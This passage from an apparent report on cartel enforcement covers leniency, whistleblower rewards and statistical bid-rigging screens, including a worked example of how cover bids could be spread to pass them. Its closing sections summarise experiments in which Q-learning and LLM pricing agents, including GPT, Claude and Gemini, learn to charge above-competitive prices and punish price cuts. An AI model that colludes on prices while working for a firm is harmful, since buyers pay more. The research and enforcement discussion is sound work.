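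Another possible cause is that firms need to apply for leniency in many places at once. A firm that confesses in one country may find that a partner has confessed first in another. Authorities in Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru opened several investigations into members of the same cartel after exchanging information from leniency applications.

Immunity from cartel fines also does not cover other offences. The bank UBS avoided a fine of €2.5 billion by reporting a cartel in yen interest-rate derivatives, but the US Justice Department prosecuted it for wire fraud, and it paid fines to financial regulators in the United States and Britain. These risks must make international firms more reluctant to confess, though they matter less for purely local cartels. Lapenta notes that the threat of punishment in several countries can also push a firm to confess.

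Firms confess partly because they fear being caught anyway, so weaker independent detection would make leniency less effective everywhere. The OECD reports that new cartel investigations fell by around a third over the decade. Authorities' budgets grew over the same period, but a surge of mergers and new digital regulation may have taken up staff time.

This evidence is hard to interpret because many investigations start with a confession, so a shortage of confessions would itself reduce the number of investigations. The year 2020 comes closer to a test of whether fewer inspections lead to fewer leniency applications, because the pandemic kept inspectors at home. Surprise inspections fell by 64 per cent and leniency applications by 46 per cent. But lockdowns may also have made it harder for firms to gather evidence and apply. In 2023, applications rose by 58 per cent even though inspections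 fell by 13 per cent.

A more encouraging possibility is that fewer firms apply for leniency because fewer collude. Some of the largest cartel fines ever, including those against truck makers and currency traders, came between 2016 and 2018, and the OECD suggests that they may have deterred other firms. Lapenta doubts this explanation because some studies find that the share of cartels escaping detection has stayed high and fairly constant. But estimates of that share are too uncertain to settle the question.

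Lapenta concludes that no single cause explains the fall, and the recovery makes that conclusion more convincing. Generous settlements may also have contributed. Around 40 per cent of cartel investigations in OECD countries from 2017 to 2021 ended in a settlement, which usually brings a lower fine. A firm that expects to settle can wait to see whether the authority builds a case before cooperating.

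### Better terms for the first firm, and money for employees

Some authorities have responded by making early confession more attractive. Britain's CMA issued new leniency guidance on 28 October 2025 that favours the first firm to apply, which fits Harrington's argument against discounts for later applicants. The guidance also addresses competitors who share a pricing algorithm.

Authorities can also pay employees of cartel members to report the cartel. An employee may know as much about it as the firm does and has less to lose if it collapses. In Britain, a whistleblower can receive up to £250,000.

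In the United States, a whistleblower can receive between 15 and 30 per cent of the money the government collects in cases that bring in at least $1 million. The Justice Department launched this programme with the US Postal Service on 8 July 2025, according to Weil's *A Million Reasons to Report* (2026). If the government collected $100 million, the reward would be between $15 million and $30 million, many times the British maximum.

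The first whistleblower award came on 29 January 2026. An individual received $1 million for information about EBLOCK, which runs online auctions of used vehicles, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*. EBLOCK had bought a rival platform in 2020 and failed to stop a bid-rigging scheme there.

Employees of the acquired platform gave a second company access to other bidders' confidential bids, and the two companies agreed on the maximum that either would pay for certain cars. When they resold the cars, they used custom software to place fake bids in the names of real dealers. EBLOCK agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine, and the whistleblower received about 30 per cent of it, the top of the range.

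Because the Postal Service is involved, a case needs some connection with the mail, which had raised doubts about how many cartels the programme could reach. The EBLOCK scheme took place online, but the conspirators had mailed some of its paperwork. Mondaq's *DOJ's First Antitrust Whistleblower Payout Signals a New Enforcement Playbook* infers from this that the programme can reach a wide range of conduct.

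Rewards for employees may also bring in more leniency applications. A firm that used to worry only about its partners reporting the cartel must now worry about its own staff doing so, and the Justice Department encourages employees to report before their employers do. The laboratory evidence supports this strategy only indirectly, because each firm in those experiments was a single person who kept the reward and had no job to lose, whereas a real whistleblower may lose their career.

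Mondaq reports that Omeed Assefi, then in charge of the Antitrust Division's criminal work, described "a frenzy of people coming forward". A rush of tips shows that the money attracts informants. As with the confessions that followed the 1993 reform, it will take years of data to tell whether fewer cartels form.

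## How do screens pick out cartels from market data?

A screen is a statistical test that flags markets, firms or bids whose data look more like collusion than competition. Unlike leniency and whistleblower rewards, it does not depend on an insider coming forward. An authority can often run a screen on public records without alerting the firms, which matters because suspects who hear of an inquiry may destroy evidence.

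Structural screens pick out markets where collusion would be easy. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, name some of the usual conditions: a few firms that deal with each other repeatedly, can observe each other's behaviour and face little threat from newcomers. A market with only three sellers may still be fiercely competitive, so a structural screen can show only that collusion is more or less likely in an industry, as Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2017) point out in *Screening for Bid-rigging*. Behavioural screens examine what particular firms did, such as the prices they charged or the bids they submitted.

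Much of the research on behavioural screens concerns public procurement, where governments invite sealed bids and the lowest usually wins. Firms that rig bids agree on the winner in advance, and the others stay out or submit cover bids that are deliberately too high to win. Procurement offices often record the losing bids too, so investigators can see much more than the final price.

### Why rigged prices vary less

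A high price is the most obvious sign of a cartel, but authorities rarely know firms' costs well enough to say what the competitive price would be. The US Federal Trade Commission has long monitored petrol prices for unexplained peaks. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) reports that the peaks the Commission had found by then were either brief or had an obvious cause, such as a broken pipeline. In the 1970s a special unit of the US Justice Department looked for identical bids instead, but it found no conspiracies in six years.

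Low price variance has proved more useful. Cartel prices tend to respond less to changes in cost than competitive prices do, and economists have suggested several reasons. Changing an agreed price requires another round of negotiation. Members know only their own costs, and if the cartel adjusted prices to reported costs, each member would have a reason to lie. A cartel may also pass on only part of a cost increase to avoid making buyers suspicious. Imhof and colleagues find none of these explanations wholly convincing.

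These reasons concern prices over time, but the explanation within a single tender is simpler. Honest bidders calculate their own costs, which differ because one firm is busier than another or further from the site. A firm submitting a cover bid only has to bid more than the agreed winner, preferably without looking absurdly expensive to the buyer, so it doesn't need to calculate its costs.

The usual measure of spread is the coefficient of variation:

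coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean.

Bids of 100, 101 and 102 have a mean of 101 and a standard deviation of 1, so their coefficient of variation is about 1 per cent. Bids of 88, 100 and 115 have the same mean but a standard deviation of about 13.5, which gives about 13 per cent. A variance screen would flag the first set.

Honest bids can be just as close together. If three builders buy asphalt from the same plant, pay the same wages and bid for a routine job, their costs will be almost equal, and competition will push their bids towards those costs. A small spread is therefore weak evidence of collusion until we know what spread is normal for the industry.

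### The frozen-perch cartel

Abrantes-Metz and colleagues measured how one industry changed when a cartel collapsed. Several suppliers had rigged bids for frozen seafood sold to a US military purchasing centre in Philadelphia. The researchers had weekly prices for frozen perch from 1987 to 1989, a period that included the collapse, and used the price of fresh perch as a measure of cost.

After the collapse, the average price fell by 16 per cent, from $3.54 to $2.97 a pound, while its standard deviation rose by 263 per cent. The coefficient of variation went from 2.2 to 9.5 per cent. The standard deviation of costs rose by only 52 per cent, too little to explain the change in prices. A sudden shift like this is called a structural break, and screens can test for one directly. A lasting change in the level or variability of prices, with no matching change in costs, may mark the beginning or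 end of a cartel.

The researchers then looked for the same signature among more than 260 petrol stations in and around Louisville, Kentucky, using prices from 1996 to 2002. They expected a local cartel to appear as a cluster of neighbouring stations with high, steady prices, but they found no such cluster. The coefficient of variation at the most variable station was only about one and a half times that at the least variable, whereas the figure for perch had more than quadrupled.

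Louisville's stations may have been competing, or the screen may have missed their collusion. Nobody had studied a petrol cartel there that could serve as a comparison, and price variance does not fall in every cartel. Imhof and colleagues cite a study that found steadier prices during collusion in the international cartel for lysine, an animal-feed additive, but could not confirm the pattern in the one for citric acid. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues ended up unsure whether screening was a good use of an authority's resources.

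### The Swiss road builders

The Swiss Competition Commission began a screening project in 2008 that eventually led to a conviction. Imhof and colleagues had the bids for 282 road-building contracts that one canton awarded between 2004 and 2010. The bids came from 138 firms, and nobody had accused any of them of collusion.

A benchmark came from an earlier case in the canton of Ticino, where road builders met weekly and rigged every tender from January 1999 to March 2005. The coefficient of variation of their bids averaged 3 per cent during the cartel and 9.8 per cent afterwards. In a looser cartel in the canton of Aargau, it averaged 6 per cent for rigged contracts.

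The Commission had also noticed that rigged bids often have a particular shape. The losing bids lie close together, with a larger gap between them and the winner. Witnesses said that cartels usually kept the winning bid 3 to 5 per cent below the next one, because a buyer that also considers quality might otherwise choose the wrong firm. Imhof and colleagues turned this into a second screen:

relative distance = gap between the two lowest bids / standard deviation of the losing bids.

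Suppose four firms bid 100, 105, 106 and 107 for a contract, and the lowest bid wins. The relative distance is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids. Here the gap is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, so the relative distance is 5. Imhof and colleagues treated any value above 1 as suspicious.

That threshold makes tenders with few bidders more likely to look rigged, because evenly spaced bids give 1.41 with three bidders, 1 with four and 0.53 with seven. But the researchers obtained similar results when they divided by the average gap between losing bids instead, which gives 1 for evenly spaced bids regardless of the number of bidders.

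Neither screen revealed a suspicious period in the canton as a whole. A cartel that includes only some firms, or rigs only some contracts, can disappear in the average. So Imhof and colleagues narrowed the search in steps:

- They kept the contracts with a coefficient of variation of at most 6 per cent and a relative distance above 1, which left 80 of the 282.
- They listed the firms that had bid for at least a tenth of those contracts. There were 17, and the same 17 appeared when the thresholds were stricter.
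- They checked which of the 17 regularly bid against each other, and found a group of six.
- They mapped the group's bids, which were concentrated in one region with few local road builders and hills that kept outsiders away.

Finally, they tested for rotation. A cartel member that gives up a contract expects something in return, usually a later contract if the members don't pay each other. The researchers rescaled each tender's bids so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1, then compared the suspects in pairs. Two competing firms should sometimes both bid low for the same contract, but the suspects almost never did. When one suspect won, the others' bids were at least 0.4, and the two firms in each pair gave way to each other about equally often.

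The Commission opened an investigation in 2013, searched the firms' premises and found proof of collusion. It fined eight firms in 2016. This case is stronger evidence for screening than a successful test on a known cartel, because the screen came before the investigation and the searches could have proved it wrong. But it is only one case, and the screen's thresholds came from cartels in the same country and industry.

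### Bids that ignore costs, and contracts won by a hair

Other screens test whether bids follow costs. In a classic study of road-paving auctions, Porter and Zona found that honest bids responded to factors that should affect a firm's costs, such as how much work it already had, but the losing bids of suspected ring members did not.

Tests based on costs may not be enough to expose a well-organised cartel, because its members can take costs into account when they rig bids. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) finds that the Ticino cartel did this and allocated contracts as efficiently as a cartel can in theory. The variance screen still clearly separates that cartel's rigged tenders from later ones.

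Bid rotation is also an ambiguous sign of collusion. A firm that has just won several contracts may bid high for the next because its crews are busy, so honest firms can appear to take turns. A firm that won last year's contract may win again because it knows the job. Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022) separate these explanations from collusion in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* by looking only at contracts won or lost by a very small margin.

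An honest firm that often lost by a tiny margin would lower its bids, because it could win those contracts by bidding very slightly less, at almost no cost. So when only two bids are close, each firm must win about half the time, regardless of whether it is busy or held the contract before. A cartel member that has agreed to lose does not lower its bid, however narrow the margin.

The researchers tested this on auctions to supply milk to schools in Ohio, where several dairies near Cincinnati had agreed not to undercut the firm that had supplied a school district the year before. The previous supplier won 86 per cent of the cartel's auctions (leaving out two years when the cartel broke down) and 81 per cent of auctions without cartel members, so the overall rates are too similar to be much use for detecting the cartel. In very close auctions, however, winners in the cartel were 38 percentage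 points more likely than losers to be the previous supplier. The difference among the other firms was 7 points, which could have been due to chance.

They then examined about 11,000 construction auctions held by towns in Japan's Tohoku region. Narrow winners were 18 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to have held the contract before, and they had less other work under way. The difference in workload appeared only among high bids, as we would expect if collusion raises prices, but the advantage of previous winners persisted among low bids. No such difference appeared between the second- and third-lowest bidders, whose order should not matter to a cartel. No authority has charged these firms, so nobody can check the result against a conviction.

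Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto (2022), in *A Study of Bid-rigging in Procurement Auctions*, applied the workload test in five places. In Indonesia, they estimated that at least 5 per cent of nearly tied electronic tenders were not competitive. They could not reject competition in Georgia, Mongolia, Malta or California. The test detects only cartels that rotate, so these results do not rule out other kinds of bid rigging there.

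The Swiss screen flags suspiciously large winning margins, while the Ohio screen flags a suspiciously one-sided set of tiny margins. A cartel could have reason to produce either pattern. A wide gap keeps the chosen winner from losing by accident, but it also tempts that firm to raise its bid and take more than its partners agreed to. A narrow gap removes that temptation. The OECD has noted that no single screen can find every type of cartel.

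### Machine learning, and what happens abroad

A machine-learning screen combines many markers. Researchers label past tenders as rigged or competitive, usually based on decisions by courts or competition authorities. They give a program these labels and each tender's coefficient of variation, relative distance and similar statistics. The program learns which combinations of statistics best separate the two groups, and the researchers test it on tenders outside the training data.

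In *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels*, Huber, Imhof and Ishii classified 88 to 97 per cent of tenders correctly when they trained and tested their models on data from a cartel in Okinawa, Japan. Accuracy fell substantially when they trained a model on Swiss data and used it on Japanese data, or the reverse. Competitive Japanese bids resembled rigged Swiss ones on some of the screens, so a threshold set on Swiss data would have wrongly flagged them as rigged.

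Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, improved on this by analysing related tenders together. Their model links tenders that have many bidders in common. If firms A, B, C and D bid for one contract and A, B, C and E for another, the two tenders share three of five bidders, a similarity of 0.6. The model gives more weight to similar tenders and to those close together in time, so one odd tender in a rigged series is less likely to cause an error.

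The model was right 91 per cent of the time when trained on some of eight markets in Switzerland and Okinawa and tested on the others. Adding data from Brazil, Finland and Sweden brought the total to twelve markets and lowered accuracy to 84 per cent, still 10 percentage points better than an older method. The model did badly on US milk auctions, where collusion had hardly changed the spread of bids and so left little for a model trained on other markets to detect.

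*Public procurement cartels* (Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in a larger test, using public data on 73 cartels in seven European countries. Its model was 70 to 84 per cent accurate across different countries and types of cartel, compared with 97 per cent when trained and tested on a single cartel. An authority looking for an unknown cartel should expect accuracy closer to the lower range.

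Honest bids from firms outside the cartel also make detection harder, because they obscure the cartel's bidding pattern. Accuracy can fall from 84 per cent to between 61 and 77 per cent, according to earlier results that Imhof, Viklund and Huber cite. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Huber and Imhof, 2020) recovered 4 to 5 percentage points of accuracy by calculating screens for every possible subgroup of bidders in a tender.

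### Most alarms may be false

Even an accurate screen can produce mostly false alarms if cartels are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 markets are collusive, and a screen catches 80 per cent of these but flags 10 per cent of the competitive ones. It would flag 135 markets, of which 95 would be competitive.

| | Collusive markets | Competitive markets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
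| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged markets, 40 are collusive, or about 30 per cent. If there were only 10 collusive markets in total, the share would be 7 per cent. An authority cannot calculate this share for real markets, because nobody knows how many cartels there are.

The example also shows why accuracy is a poor way to judge a screen. This screen classifies 895 of the 1,000 markets correctly, an accuracy of 89.5 per cent. A program that labelled every market competitive would be 95 per cent accurate but detect no cartels.

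One remedy is to start with a structural screen. Suppose it narrows the search to 200 markets that contain 30 of the 50 cartels. The behavioural screen would then flag 24 collusive markets and 17 competitive ones, so about 59 per cent of its flags would be correct. However, the search would miss the 20 cartels in the markets that the structural screen excluded.

An authority can also require two screens to agree, as Imhof, Karagök and Rutz did. If the second is as good as the first and its errors are unrelated, 32 collusive markets and about 10 competitive ones remain flagged, so roughly three quarters of the flags are correct. But the number of missed cartels rises from 10 to 18. In *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels* (2019), Huber and Imhof found that missed cartels increase much faster than false alarms fall. An authority that can run only a few investigations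 may reasonably accept missing more cartels, since each false alarm could send inspectors to search an innocent firm.

### What authorities have found

Screening is now common. In a survey from the first half of 2024, 28 of 38 jurisdictions used proactive detection tools, most often to analyse procurement data (OECD, 2025). Most of the others lacked the staff, software or data. In France and Germany, the law prevents the authority from obtaining unpublished procurement data unless it already suspects a cartel, so it can't use that data to find the first signs of one.

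Fewer reports describe results. Over five years, South Korea imposed fines in five cases in which it used its bid-rigging indicator system. Brazil opened one case on information from people, then used screening tools to help build it by finding patterns in more than 4,500 bids. Denmark's machine-learning tool, Bid Viewer, flagged known cartels in old data, but by 2022 it had not found a new one.

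Screens may succeed more often than the published record suggests, since authorities rarely disclose how they screen or how often it works. Britain's CMA took the opposite approach in 2017 and released a free screening tool so that public buyers could check their own tenders. *‘Screening for Cartels’ in Public Procurement* (2019), a critique of the project, asks in its subtitle whether the tool was "fool's gold". A cartel can run a public tool on its bids before submitting them, which gives authorities a good reason to keep their screens secret.

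### Can cartels learn to pass?

Some screens are easy to fool. The four bids used earlier, 100, 105, 106 and 107, have a coefficient of variation of 3 per cent and a relative distance of 5. If the losers instead bid 104, 113 and 125, these change to 10 per cent and 0.4, and the tender passes both Swiss screens. The winner still gets the contract at 100. The cover bidders give up no profit, though a firm that bids 125 may worry about looking too expensive to be invited again.

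Abrantes-Metz and colleagues were more optimistic about their own version of the variance screen, which follows prices over time. A cartel that wants its price to move as it would under competition has to keep agreeing on new prices, and each agreement takes effort and creates another chance of discovery.

Evading the narrow-margin test also creates problems for a cartel. A cartel that always favours the previous supplier could have that firm bid well below the others to avoid close contests, but unusually few narrow wins is itself a suspicious pattern that another test can detect. The cartel could instead let other firms win more often, but this may give contracts to firms with higher costs and makes the scheme harder to organise.

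Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues call a test "safe" if its rate of false positives falls to zero as the data accumulate. They argue that safe tests never help a cartel, even one that knows it is being watched, because a member can break away and compete honestly without fear of being flagged. With an unsafe test, honest competition might trigger an investigation. The cartel could use that risk to deter members from undercutting it, much as players in the laboratory used fines to punish partners who undercut them.

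### From a flag to a case

A screen gives a reason to investigate an industry. In Harrington (2006), screening is only the first phase, and a flagged industry warrants closer study of whether collusion or competition better explains the data. That study may find an innocent cause, such as a shared supplier or a change in the tender rules.

Before a surprise inspection, an authority must have reason to suspect specific firms. Imhof, Viklund and Huber note that tests of a whole market rarely provide this, whereas a screen that flags particular tenders shows who bid and where. Karagök and Müller (2024), in *Screening for bid rigging in road construction*, say the Swiss Commission's aim is to find reasonable grounds for suspicion. They also expect screening to encourage leniency applications, as the confession game predicts.

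Screens can also help an authority obtain a warrant. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari (2010) describe how parties to private lawsuits use them, for example to estimate damages or to argue over whether a case should go ahead. A company can screen its own data when deciding whether to apply for leniency.

But a flag does not prove an agreement, even when the statistics rule out ordinary competition. Tacit collusion, which is generally legal, can produce the same steady prices as a cartel, and this is a bigger problem with pricing agents. In the Swiss case, the Commission used the bids to decide which firms to investigate, and found its proof of collusion through those investigations.

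## Do AI pricing agents collude?

Pricing agents in simulated markets often charge more than the Nash price without being told to. It is harder to show that they collude in Harrington's sense, which requires that they punish price cuts. Most of the detailed evidence comes from simulations, where researchers can run the same market many times and intervene in it. Researchers who study real markets can measure prices but seldom see the software.

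### Two Q-learning agents

Much of this research began with the 2020 experiments of Calvano and colleagues, in which two Q-learning agents competed in the standard test market. The researchers varied how much weight an agent gives to new results and how quickly it stops trying prices at random, testing 10,000 combinations of these two settings. They ran 1,000 separate markets for each combination, and nearly all of them settled, meaning that neither agent's strategy changed for 100,000 rounds. The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all settings.

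To find out why neither agent undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price. The other agent cut its price too, and after a limited period of low prices, both gradually returned to their previous prices. Nobody had programmed this response, which resembles the temporary punishments described earlier.

The researchers also checked whether the agents could have earned more by changing strategy. In the experiment they examined most closely, the index averaged 0.85, and in about half of the markets each agent's strategy was the best response to the other's. Across all the markets, the average agent could have gained only 0.2 per cent by switching to its best response. This check covers only the situations that arose once the market had settled. The agents were less reliable in situations they rarely met, including those that follow a price cut, and their strategies were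 almost never optimal in every situation.

Impatience had roughly the effect theory predicts. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, which is below the threshold for collusion in this market, the index fell to 0.16. The coarse price grid alone could produce an index of 0.12. At still lower discount factors the index rose slightly again, which theory does not predict. They suspect that lowering the discount factor also made the agents learn less well.

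### Slow, identical and perhaps mistaken

With settings in the middle of the range, the agents needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years for a shop that changed its price every hour. Most of the delay comes from random experimentation. At these settings, the chance that an agent picks its price at random after t rounds is exp(−t/100,000), which is 37 per cent after 100,000 rounds. (Calvano and colleagues give 14 per cent, which does not match their formula.) *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that an agent cannot learn to collude with a rival that prices at random, because that rival does not punish price cuts.

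Calvano and colleagues reply that their agents began to raise prices long before they settled. A firm could also train its agent in a simulator first, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, cites a study in which collusion broke down when agents moved from the training environment to the market. Faster algorithms answer the objection better. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tested algorithms more advanced than Q-learning, and in some runs they reached collusive prices much sooner, with each agent responding optimally to the other.

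Another objection is that both firms used the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues varied the firms' costs and demand and added a third and fourth competitor. Collusion weakened as firms joined but remained substantial. The study did not settle what happens when the algorithms differ. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), an earlier review, describes an experiment that paired ordinary Q-learning with a faster version built on a neural network. The faster agent exploited the slower one instead of colluding with it.

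The most serious objection is that the agents may be charging high prices by mistake. Suppose an agent, by chance, tries low prices only when its rival's price is also low. It earns little, so it learns to avoid low prices. If both agents do this, prices stay high even though either firm would earn more by cutting its price. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning firms can get stuck at high prices in this way, and cites Abada and Lambin, who attribute seemingly collusive results to incomplete exploration. Calvano and colleagues call such collusion "spurious" and use "genuine" only for high prices that depend on reward and punishment.

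The evidence conflicts on whether exploration prevents collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning agents that explored enough did not collude. In the 2020 experiments, however, the index and the share of markets in which both agents responded optimally tended to be highest where the agents explored most. If too little exploration had caused the high prices, we would expect the opposite. In a later exchange about algorithms that update one estimate at a time, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintained in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that such algorithms do learn genuine collusion if they explore at random. Whether agents collude seems to depend on fine details of how they explore.

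Whether pricing agents collude also depends on the algorithm. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven other learning algorithms in every possible pairing, in a market where the firm with the lower price wins every customer. After ten million rounds, prices were near the competitive level in 25 of the 28 pairings. The 2025 review finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. The 2020 experiments showed that simple software can learn to punish price cuts, but they are a poor guide to how often real pricing software does so.

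### Two harmless-looking prompts

Large language models don't need the long training. Fish and colleagues put two agents based on GPT-4 in the same market for 300 rounds and measured the results over the last 50. They compared two prompts, running each 21 times. In both, they told the agents to make long-run profit the top priority and to explore different strategies. They then warned against actions that "undermine profitability" in one prompt, and noted in the other that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

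Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the prompt about selling more, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the Nash price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92, and the average profit gave an index of 0.55. With the prompt about profitability, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the firms' joint profit came close to the monopoly maximum.

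The second sentence gave the model no new information. When the researchers asked whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. A manager could write either prompt without thinking of collusion, and could not easily predict which would cost customers more.

Prices also stayed high when demand varied randomly and when the products differed in quality. When the two firms used different prompts, both still charged more than the Nash price, but the agent with the prompt about selling more charged less than its rival and earned more. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a model released two months earlier, using the profitability prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the index was 0.43, so the effect persisted after two years of progress in language models.

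Agents that bid in auctions can also keep prices below the competitive level. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, with the higher bidder paying its own bid. If the item is worth 100, competition should push both bids to 100 and leave the bidders no profit. When the prompt noted that lower bids mean lower payments, each agent earned 11.5 per round on average, so the seller received about 77. When the prompt noted that higher bids win more often, each agent earned 0.6 and the seller received almost the full value. Each prompt was tested in only 12 runs.

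### More agents, and different ones

Real markets often have more than two sellers, and the sellers may buy their software from different suppliers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using DeepSeek-R1, an open model that they ran on their own computers. They ran each version of the market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each, and stopped a run early if all prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds.

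They conclude that adding agents breaks up collusion. They report prices 22 per cent above the competitive level with two agents, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. But they measured every price against 1.47, the Nash price for two firms, and the Nash price falls as firms join the market. The benchmarks below follow from the demand formula for each number of firms.

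| Agents | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Price above Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Measured this way, three agents charged the full monopoly price, and four raised the price by about as much as two agents did. Five agents never settled, but even their lowest price in the final round was 15 per cent above the Nash price. More competitors seem to make coordination harder, since four agents took 542 rounds to settle and two took 195. But the results do not show that a market with five agents is competitive.

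Differences between agents had a clearer effect. Keppo and colleagues wrote a discount factor into each prompt. Two agents with a factor of 0.95 charged 1.80, two with a factor of 0 charged the Nash price, and a mixed pair charged 1.62. Fish and colleagues found no such effect when they told their agents that earlier profit is preferable to later profit. The average price was 1.685 with that instruction and 1.689 without it. The two results are compatible because agents with a factor of 0 ignore future profit, whereas agents with a mild preference for early profit still gain from colluding.

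Hiding one firm's prices from the other reduced the average price to 1.58. The reason is easy to see in the example from the first section, where each firm earns 4 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one, and a firm that cheats earns 6. Let ρ be the chance that a rival notices the cheating and responds with low prices forever. The model in Keppo and colleagues' paper then gives this condition for collusion:

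δ ≥ (6 − 4) / [(6 − 4) + ρ × (4 − 2)] = 1 / (1 + ρ).

If rivals always notice, the discount factor must be at least 1/2, as before. If they notice half the time, it must be at least 2/3. If they never notice, no discount factor below 1 is enough.

Pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent also kept prices fairly low, at 2 to 8 per cent above the Nash price, and the pair never settled. But a large and a small version of the same language model charged 1.78, almost as much as two large ones. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one to follow. Mixing different agents can therefore weaken coordination or leave it intact, depending on how the agents differ.

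### Four models in one market

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested variety more directly, with four firms and models from four companies. Lee used each company's cheapest current model with reasoning set to the minimum, so the results describe only those small models. Each market ran for 200 rounds, with 20 runs per combination. Lee adapted the prompt from Fish and colleagues' profitability prompt. The Nash price for four firms is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

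| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
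| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT markets show how the index can mislead. Their score is below zero, as if the firms had competed fiercely, but most of them drifted to prices far above the monopoly level and lost their customers, which left buyers worse off than a cartel would have.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00, the highest starting price of any model, and then lowered their prices less than the others did. Markets where Gemini competed with Claude or DeepSeek were more collusive than the average of the corresponding single-model markets. Claude agents opened at 2.50 and followed DeepSeek's early price cuts further down. Only the market with all four models was clearly more competitive than the single-model average.

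The result for any single mixed market is weak evidence. Lee collected the runs in two batches of ten, and the index for the market mixing Gemini and GPT was 0.05 in one batch and 0.65 in the other. No effect of mixing remained statistically significant on Lee's main test after a correction for testing seven mixtures. The evidence for differences between the single-model markets is much stronger.

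### The same model, set up differently

A firm also decides what its agent sees and how often it acts, and these choices can matter as much as the model. Bichler and colleagues started with agents like those of Fish and colleagues, which see every recent price and set a new one each round. In the standard market, these agents charged about the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the detailed history with a summary, roughly halved the gap between the agents' price and the Nash price. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers made both changes, had the agents update less often, and drew prices at random from a distribution that the model supplied. They ran each version only five times, and results varied widely between runs.

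The contrast was even sharper where the cheaper firm wins every customer, so competition should leave buyers almost all the gain from trade. Agents that saw the detailed history left buyers 15 per cent of that gain, while agents that worked from summaries and updated every 25 or 50 rounds left them 95 per cent. An auditor who knew only the model and the prompt could not have predicted which result the agents would produce.

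Firms may adopt language-model pricing agents even if prices do not rise. Over 2,000 rounds against four standard learning algorithms, the agents that worked from summaries earned 71 to 72 per cent of the market's profit by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. This undercutting is good for buyers in the short run. It also gives firms that use the standard algorithms a reason to buy language-model agents.

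### Petrol, online retail and rents

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from structural breaks in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price. Most of the breaks came around the time the software spread.

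Comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, because a station might adopt it when its local market is already changing. The researchers therefore predicted which stations would adopt it from decisions at the brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions in any one local market.

The software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, according to a passage from the study that Harrington (2024) quotes. An earlier working paper by Assad estimated the increase at 28 per cent in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software. This percentage applies to the margin rather than the pump price, so a margin of 8 cents a litre would grow to about 10.

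This pattern rules out some innocent explanations. If the software had merely estimated demand better, a station with no local rivals should have gained too. The pattern also doesn't fit a theory by Brown and MacKay, in which one firm with faster pricing technology is enough to raise everybody's prices. How the programs interacted seems to have mattered. But the researchers could not inspect the programs and had to guess which stations were using them. Harrington notes that many German stations used software from one supplier, a2i Systems, so the programs may not have learned to coordinate independently.

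Lee cites a study by Musolff that found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Repricing data show pricing strategy better than average margins do because they record the price changes sellers actually made. For example, a program might undercut its rivals for a while and then return to a high price, which could lead them to raise theirs. But a person may have written the rule that raises the price, so the study is better evidence that software can carry out a collusive strategy than that it comes up with one.

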